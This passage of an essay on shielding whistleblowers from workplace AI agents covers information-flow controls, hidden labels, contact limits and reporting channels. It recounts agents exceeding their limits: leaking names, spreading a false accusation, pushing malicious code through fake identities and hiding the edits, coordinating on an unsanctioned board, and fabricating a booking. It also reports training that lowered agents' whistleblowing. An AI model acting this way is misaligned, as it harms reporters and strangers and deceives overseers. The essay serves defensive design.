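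Both designs also rely on the planner being trustworthy. They guard against malicious emails, but here the danger comes from the agent itself. This matters because FIDES lets the planner ask a second, isolated model about a hidden value and read a short answer, such as yes or no. One answer reveals little, but an agent trying to learn which of 200 employees was behind a placeholder could ask whether her name was in the first half of the staff list, then which half of that half, and so on. Eight yes-or-no answers would be enough, since $2^8 = 256$. The software therefore has to refuse all questions about a reporter's identity, however short the answer.

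Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee covers direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent can see that case 14 always goes to the investigator who handles the sales department, it can infer that the case probably involves that department without opening any files.

### Later systems and the price of the checks

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. But the checks also blocked legitimate work. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent completed 75% of the office tasks without checks and 37% with them. FIDES completed 59% with the checks on, because hiding untrusted data left the planner free to do more. Stronger models lose less work to the checks. For example, FIDES completed 41%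 of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1.

Much of the work in 2026 has gone into recovering the lost tasks. Kolluri and colleagues noticed that planners did not know which rules the software would enforce, so they kept proposing actions that it blocked. Their system, PRUDENTIA, shows the planner the rules and labels in advance. With o3-mini, it completed 59% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed 19 approvals to FIDES's 37, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%). The researchers chose not to let the agent ask for a general release of private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so a person must decide each time whether to release a reporter's name.

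*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the labels to an agent's memory. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and never sees the results. It writes the plan in a small special-purpose language so that software can check every step beforehand. *Operationalizing CaMeL* had recommended something similar, because plans in Python are hard to analyse. Results from earlier tasks stay in storage with their labels, and the planner sees only a description of each. Attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on single tasks and 0.2% on linked ones. With the checks on, the completion rate fell from 53% to 29% for single tasks and from 62.5% to 35% for linked ones. The descriptions need care too, since one such as "complaint from Maria in accounts" would reveal the reporter's name to the planner.

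Some assistants, such as one in the compliance office, have to read reporters' names, so a company also needs to control what they write or share. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, argue that a model can't reliably guard private data if it decides what to share in the same context that an adversary is trying to manipulate. Their system, FLOWSEAL, lets the assistant read the data but checks every attempt to write or share. It labels records by where they came from, so the assistant doesn't have to recognise what is sensitive. A separate model then compares the outgoing text with the protected records to catch paraphrases. Across their tests, between 0 and 3.3% of protected items leaked. The assistant completed 72% of harmless tasks, compared with 76% for the best of the older defences.

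Labels also tend to spread, a problem known as label creep. A model blends everything in its context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists tracking parts of the context separately as an open challenge. The cautious solution is to give each output the strictest label of anything in the context. If one message in 50 carries a reporter's label, a summary of 20 messages has a 33% chance of including at least one, in which case the software would have to hide the whole summary from most readers. With 100 messages in the context, the chance would be 87%.

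Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this spread among five agents working on 20-step tasks. When four of the steps brought in sensitive data, the share of steps marked as sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher if messages passed through a central coordinator than if the agents communicated directly. Giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement stopped it, so a person or program has to be able to remove labels.

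Hiding reporters' names would probably prevent fewer tasks than these completion rates suggest. Most of the tasks lost in SPA were lost because its rules stop untrusted data from influencing important actions. Nearly every email from outside is untrusted, but very few messages in a company identify a reporter. This is an inference, because the FIDES tests hid data only for being untrusted, never for being confidential.

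### A report about the mail agent

A company of 200 people uses an agent to sort everyone's mail, draft replies and book meetings. An employee in customer service notices that the agent has been marking customers' complaints as answered when nobody has replied. If she emails the compliance office about it, the agent will read her report before anyone else. It could also see her name later, when other people work on the case.

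| Where the name could enter | How it gets there | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Her report, or an automatic acknowledgement | Take reports by phone or an outside web form, and reply through that form |
| Calendar | Her interview with the investigator | Arrange it by phone and make no entry |
| Ticket | The "requested by" line when someone asks IT to check the agent | File it in the compliance office's name, with only a case number |
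| Search index | A copy of the investigator's notes | Exclude the notes from the company-wide index and delete any copies already there |
| Stored memory | The agent's own notes from a session in which it saw the name | Delete those notes, or restore a version from before the report |
| Logs | Her visit to the form, or her searches for unanswered complaints | Keep access logs where the agent can't search them, and let her use her own phone |
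| Summary by another agent | A weekly digest of open cases, emailed to managers | Give the digest the same label as the report and keep it out of the mail system |

Some of these measures can themselves give her away. A private calendar entry hides the subject of a meeting, but if she and the investigator are both "busy" from two to three, the agent can still connect them. Deleting the agent's notes the day after she calls would suggest that somebody had complained, so the company should clear them on a regular schedule. Access logs are harder because they may show what she did before she made the report. If she opened a dozen complaints that belonged to colleagues, to see whether anyone had answered them, she did so before anyone knew she needed protection. The company therefore has to hide access logs from the agent at all times.

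The digest shows why blocking the original file isn't enough. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a restriction has to remain in force when one agent hands work to another, and that a stored copy can remain after permission to read the original has ended. When the company blocks the mail agent from the compliance folder, it also has to check any helper agents that started work earlier and messages already waiting to go out.

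The reporter's name can also enter the agent's context through a user's request. FIDES normally treats what a user types as public, so if the compliance officer writes "find a time for me to see Maria about her complaint", no label keeps the name out. The officer needs another way to book that meeting, and training to remember to use it.

The company can test all this without inventing a reporter. It can put a random string in the compliance folder and, over the following weeks, search everything the mail agent has read for that string. Zhou and Zhang recommend testing for what an agent could do without permission as well as what it did. The company should also try to open the folder, the logs and the index from the agent's account, because an agent that has never opened the folder may only have lacked a reason to.

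The label should also cover the text of the report, because its style or details could identify her even without her name. Any of these measures can fail, so the company still needs to limit what the agent can send.

### When the same model sorts the reports

If the compliance office receives hundreds of reports a month, it may want an AI system to sort them by subject and urgency. The mail agent can't do this, since it would be reading reports about itself. But many companies use one model for most of their work, so the sorting system may well be another copy of the model that runs the mail agent.

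A second copy doesn't automatically share what it reads. If it has no stored memory, no tools and no access to the mail agent's files, it can pass on information only through its output. The company can restrict that output by having the copy choose from a fixed list, as the isolated model does in FIDES. Four subjects and two levels of urgency give eight possible answers, so even a copy that deliberately used its answer as a signal could at best narrow 200 employees down to 25. Three answers about the same report would allow $8^3 = 512$ combinations, enough to identify any one of the 200, so the system should sort each report only once. The company should also put the results in a list that the mail agent can't read, and keep the reports out of any data it uses to train later versions of the model.

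None of this makes the sorting accurate. The copy may share the mail agent's mistake of counting an automatic reply as an answer to a complaint. It would then rank the report as unimportant without any intention of protecting the agent. A model from another developer might make different mistakes, but it is safer to have the form ask whether the report concerns an AI system and to send every "yes" straight to a person.

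Some reporters will tick the wrong box, so staff should also read a random sample of the reports that the system ranks low. If 10 of 200 such reports deserved a higher rank, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. Reports can also contain text written to manipulate the sorting system. If the system has no tools and can only choose from a fixed list of answers, the worst it can do is put a report in the wrong pile.

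### An agent that can't ask what went wrong

The mail agent may have made an honest mistake, such as counting "We have received your message" as an answer. If it could ask the employee which complaints she meant, it might find the fault within a minute. If she was mistaken because a colleague had answered those customers by phone, the agent might point to the colleague's note.

An investigator can pass questions between the agent and the reporter, but this takes longer, and each answer may reveal something about her. For this fault, the agent needs only the complaints. As with the purchasing agent's orders, the investigator can mix the reported complaints with others, for example by giving the agent 30 from the past month and asking how it decided that each had an answer. A wrong rule would show up in several of them.

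Sometimes the reporter's account is the only evidence, as when the agent told her on an unrecorded call to stop asking about complaints. Any question specific enough for the agent to answer would then identify her. She should decide whether the investigator asks it, since she bears the risk. If she refuses, the company can record future calls and restrict the agent in the meantime, but it should be slower to draw conclusions about what happened.

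### Withholding a name and denying a report

The company can refuse to tell the agent who reported it without saying anything false, but telling the agent that nobody has reported it, when somebody has, is a lie. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to be honest and to avoid deceptive actions. These requirements don't settle how honest people should be with Claude. But a company that depends on an agent's honesty has some reason to be honest with the agent in return, particularly if it wants the agent to believe what investigators say.

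Withholding a name is also much easier to justify than denying that a report exists, which takes away the agent's chance to answer at all. As with a private flag on Wikipedia, the agent can usually still answer the accusation without knowing who made it, while the employee who reported the agent may lose a great deal if it learns her name.

A lie is also harder to maintain, because staff would have to keep every ticket, calendar entry and log consistent with it. A single stray message could expose it, and the agent would then have less reason to believe anything else the company told it, including that audits are random.

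Agents that suspect a situation is staged can also behave worse. When a booking site failed to open in the joint test by Baek and colleagues, one agent decided it must be in a test and made up a reservation. This was rare, occurring in only one of the 12 tasks. Still, an agent that expects people to stage situations might treat a real investigation as another test.

Staff are most tempted to lie when the agent asks directly whether anyone has reported it. If they truthfully say "no" when there is no report and decline to answer when there is one, declining gives the report away. They can avoid this by always replying that the company doesn't tell agents whether reports exist. If a report exists 5% of the times the agent asks, the chance that one exists is still 5% after this reply.

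Always answering "no" would do better only against an agent that didn't know about the policy, and an agent that reads the company's mail may well find out. Once it knew, it would learn nothing from the answer. A single lie might be defensible in an emergency, such as when staff need ten minutes to stop an agent from doing serious harm, but usually they could cut off its access first and answer its questions afterwards.

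Once the investigation is over, the company can tell the mail agent which complaints it marked wrongly and correct its instructions. The company can do this without mentioning the employee, but it shouldn't say a random audit found the errors unless one did.

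## Limiting whom an agent can contact

Suppose the mail agent works out from a calendar entry that Maria reported it. Hiding her name has failed, and because the agent's job is to send mail, it can write to her, her manager or any customer. A limit on whom the agent can contact can still protect her, because it works even if the agent knows who she is.

### Two weeks of open messaging

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of six agents with almost no limits on whom they could contact. The agents used OpenClaw, the same software as the matplotlib agent, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. They had email accounts, stored memory, access to the chat service Discord, and a shell for running commands on their own virtual machines. They could also edit their own instructions. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried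 to make them fail.

At the start, the team gave the agents only the names of lab members and told them to email each one a greeting. The agents had to find the addresses themselves, with help when they got one wrong. Leaving an address out of an agent's context therefore only weakly limits whom it can contact.

One agent, Ash, published an account of its first week on Discord and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post named six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the post was already public. Ash also removed several people from the Discord server because of allegations a researcher had made up. It could do this without messaging them, and they lost the place where they could have objected.

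Ash also gave the senders and subject lines of 124 emails to a researcher who wasn't its owner, though most of the emails were unrelated to him. In an office, a list like that could show who had written to the compliance department.

After the two weeks, a researcher falsely told Ash that a person was planning to harm Ash's owner. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and to others, and within minutes several recipients were asking about it. Ash also tried to post it on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account there was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason.

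None of this was retaliation, and people prompted most of what the agents did. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so they can't say how often such failures happen. The agents also refused some harmful requests, including one to forge the sender of an email. But once Ash had accepted a false story, nothing outside the model stopped it from writing to everyone in its address book.

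Ash could not limit its own replies either. During the argument about the published names, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. A limit on contact has to be part of the software that sends the messages.

### Malicious files sent to strangers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents contacting strangers during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model available only to approved organisations,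 took 17 of them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. It also sent people messages and files through an online file-transfer service, some of which contained harmful code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

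This maintainer was in much the same position as Shambaugh, and a limit on contact could have protected both. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access for a test and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

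The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes follow-up tests in which AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that it was targeting a real person, and the rate of attacks did not fall. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A hacking test with the filters off is weak evidence of how often an office agent would do this, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on explaining to an agent who would get hurt.

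### From a message quota to a closed network

The restrictions below run roughly from loose to strict, and a company can combine them.

| Restriction | Retaliation it blocks | Retaliation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Floods of complaints; messages to every possible reporter | One threat to a known reporter; one public post |
| A person approves each draft | Open threats and obvious smears | Plausible criticism that the approver can't easily check |
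| List of permitted recipients | Messages to anyone off the list; public posts | Messages to people on the list; requests to other agents |
| Fixed-format messages to overseers only | Threats and smears in the agent's own words | False answers; repeated filings |
| No outside access | Direct contact with anyone outside the closed system | Misleading work that staff read and act on |

A rate limit caps how many messages an agent can send in a given time. Suppose again that silencing the reporter is worth 30 to the purchasing agent, that 40 people could have reported it, and that each attempt takes 0.1 off its payoff. Without a limit, the agent targets all 40 and nets $30 - 4 = 26$. If it can write to only ten people before the investigation ends, it has a one-in-four chance of reaching the reporter and nets $7.5 - 1 = 6.5$. The limit removes three quarters of the gain, but the agent still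 gains most by using its whole quota. If it already knows the reporter's name, it needs only one message, so the limit doesn't stop it.

How well approval works depends on what the approver can judge. The approver can easily reject a threat to Maria. But if the agent drafts a note telling her manager that she has been slow to answer customers, the approver would have to look through her mail to find out whether it's true. The draft also shows the approver whom the agent suspects, so drafts about colleagues should go to someone the company already trusts with reporters' names.

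Approval also takes a lot of time. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write that coarse lists of allowed actions and mandatory approvals make agents less useful and tire the people who approve. They cite earlier research for this and did not measure it themselves, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. If an agent sends 300 emails a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, someone spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. If one draft in 3,000 is harmful, the approver sees a harmful one about once every ten working days.

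APPA, their system, is meant to reduce this burden. It checks every action automatically and needs a special ruling only when the check fails. The check uses labels, as in FIDES, and accounts for data the agent has yet to fetch. A command that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider therefore fails before it reads anything. APPA then looks for ways to make the action acceptable, such as removing the confidential part or asking an authorised person. An approval covers only that exact message, so the agent can't get a harmless draft approved and then change the text or the recipient.

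No attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs with these checks on, and the system scored between 64% and 91% for usefulness. But the checks cover who may read information and whether it comes from a trusted source. A cruel message to Maria that contained nothing confidential could pass them, so a company would need a separate rule for messages about the people who work with the agent.

A list of permitted recipients may not protect Maria, because she is a colleague and probably belongs on it. The list should be based on the agent's job and set before anyone reports anything, so that no change to it identifies her. The purchasing agent could write to suppliers and one shared purchasing inbox, but not to individual employees. The mail agent, which drafts replies for everybody, could save them for each mailbox's owner to send. Each person would then approve only their own mail, which is less tiring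 than having one person approve everything.

The list also has to account for whom other agents can contact. If the purchasing agent may message a scheduling agent that may email anyone in the company, the purchasing agent can reach everyone too, provided the scheduling agent forwards its messages. Ten agents that can each write to five people, and to one another, could each reach up to 50 people.

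Agents have cooperated in this way without permission. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board over several days to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agent's limits on contact, like its limits on reading, have to cover any request it passes on to another agent.

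If an agent, like the system that sorts reports, can only choose its messages from a fixed list, it can't write a threat. Kravchenko and colleagues use a similar channel to get answers from a temporary copy of an agent that has read untrusted data, and they warn that the copy can still choose a false answer from the list. An agent could likewise falsely report "employee misuse" every morning. The form shouldn't let it name an employee, and a limit on the number of reports would stop it from overwhelming the staff who supervise it.

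The strictest option is to cut off outside access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company trains its frontier models without live internet access. The models use a stored copy of web content instead. Campbell (2026) first reported the decision in October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

This protects outsiders during training, but many agents can't do their jobs without a connection. Once OpenAI's models are in internal use, staff can give them access to the workplace chat service Slack and to more of the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the November post. Complete isolation is also expensive. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that physically disconnecting data centres would mean stationing research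 teams at sites around the world. Even an isolated agent can harm someone who reports on it, for example by writing a misleading summary of her performance as part of its work.

### Losing the agent's own warnings

An agent can use the same channel to make threats, ask questions, raise objections and warn others. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the agents later read each other's summaries on Discord, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was trying the same thing on both of them. In the same channel, Mira asked their owner whether it should be more cautious.

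The researcher might reasonably have disliked two agents sharing suspicions about her by name. But the suspicion was correct, and the agents' owner would have wanted to know. A rule against discussing named people would have blocked Doug's warning, and a ban on messaging people would have blocked Mira's question.

Training can also make agents less likely to warn anyone. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents, all rewarded for the group's result. They tested versions of the model saved at different training steps in three staged scenarios, with 30 runs per version. In every scenario, agents could report the problem to people outside their group.

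| Scenario | Who would receive a report | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | Inspector-general | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Other agents press them to join a cyberattack | Evaluations team | 77% of runs | 0–3% from step 150 |
| Engineers can sign a doctored safety report | Regulator | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at the lowest, 53% at step 200 |

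Reporting fell and stayed low in the first two scenarios. In the third, it recovered to 68% by step 190 and then fell again, and the net change over training was not statistically significant.

The agents still almost always refused to do harm. None of the 2,400 agents in the first scenario took control, and at every stage at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. Most agents also recognised that they could report. In the cyberattack scenario, agents considered alerting the evaluations team in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, but in only 70% at step 200.

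Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. They also did not train an agent on its own in the same way for comparison, so the shared reward may not be the cause of the drop. They modelled their scenarios on the Hugging Face incident, in which none of the agents alerted a human.

When agents rarely report problems, overseers learn very little from their silence. Suppose a problem occurs in 10% of weeks and the agent never raises a false alarm. If the agent reports 77% of problems, a week without a report has a 2.5% chance of containing a problem. If it reports only 3%, the chance is 9.7%, almost the same as the 10% chance if it never reported anything.

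A narrow channel would add to this loss. The share of problems that overseers learn of is roughly the share the agent tries to report multiplied by the share of those the channel can carry. If the agent tries to report 53% of problems and the form has suitable options for 60% of those, overseers learn of about 32%. If it tries to report only 3%, the form lowers the share they learn of by about one percentage point. A narrow channel therefore blocks the most reports when the agent still tries to report many problems.

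The channel might also change how often the agent tries to give a warning. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier research in which single agents blew the whistle less often when their tasks were more complex or they had more alternatives. Having to fit a warning into a form could have a similar effect. But a form could help if the software presented it after every task and required an answer, because the agent would no longer have to take the initiative. Zarov and colleagues did not vary the channel, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

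A company can avoid much of the loss by restricting who receives the agent's messages while letting the agent write anything to its overseers. When the software blocks a message to anyone else, it should send the overseers a copy, because a blocked email telling a customer about a dangerous fault may be a warning the company needs.

### A shared inbox or a named overseer

Suppose the purchasing agent notices that a supplier's invoices look forged. It could write directly to the head of operations, who knows the supplier, can make sense of a vague warning and can ask a follow-up question within minutes. But he also decides how much authority the agent has, and if the agent can message him privately, it could press him to reverse a decision or accuse the employee who reported the agent. He could also ignore a warning about his own conduct without anyone else noticing.

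With a shared inbox, three members of staff might read each message and reply in the office's name. The agent wouldn't know who had read its message, and pressuring one reader would achieve little while the other two could see it. If the agent complained about Maria, the readers would know it had a possible motive, and could use the test from the Wikipedia case to tell an appeal from retaliation. They should check such a complaint before it reaches her manager or her personnel file. The agent should be able to send messages to the inbox but not read it, since other messages there may be about the agent.

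When several people share an inbox, each may leave a message for someone else. If three people each deal with 60% of messages, independently of one another, together they deal with 94%. If each relies on the others and deals with only 20%, the total falls to 49%, less than a single overseer who deals with 60%. The company can avoid this by making one person responsible each day, without telling the agent who it is.

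The Avalon-M1 results offer limited help with this choice, because agents reported to offices in all three scenarios and Zarov and colleagues did not compare offices with named people. At step 50, agents contacted the inspector-general in every run of the takeover scenario, so a model can evidently use an office address without knowing who is behind it. Reporting later declined, so having such an address is not enough to keep an agent reporting.

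For most messages, a shared inbox with a daily reader is the better choice, because it protects the decider and still lets the agent explain a problem in its own words. But a daily reader is too slow for emergencies, such as a forged invoice that is about to trigger a payment overnight. For these, the agent could also have a fixed-format alarm that calls whoever is on duty, with a limit on how often it can be used. The agent would also need a separate way to send warnings about the people who read the inbox, for example to the company's auditors. This should be a shared inbox too, so that the agent can't privately contact an auditor who may be investigating it.
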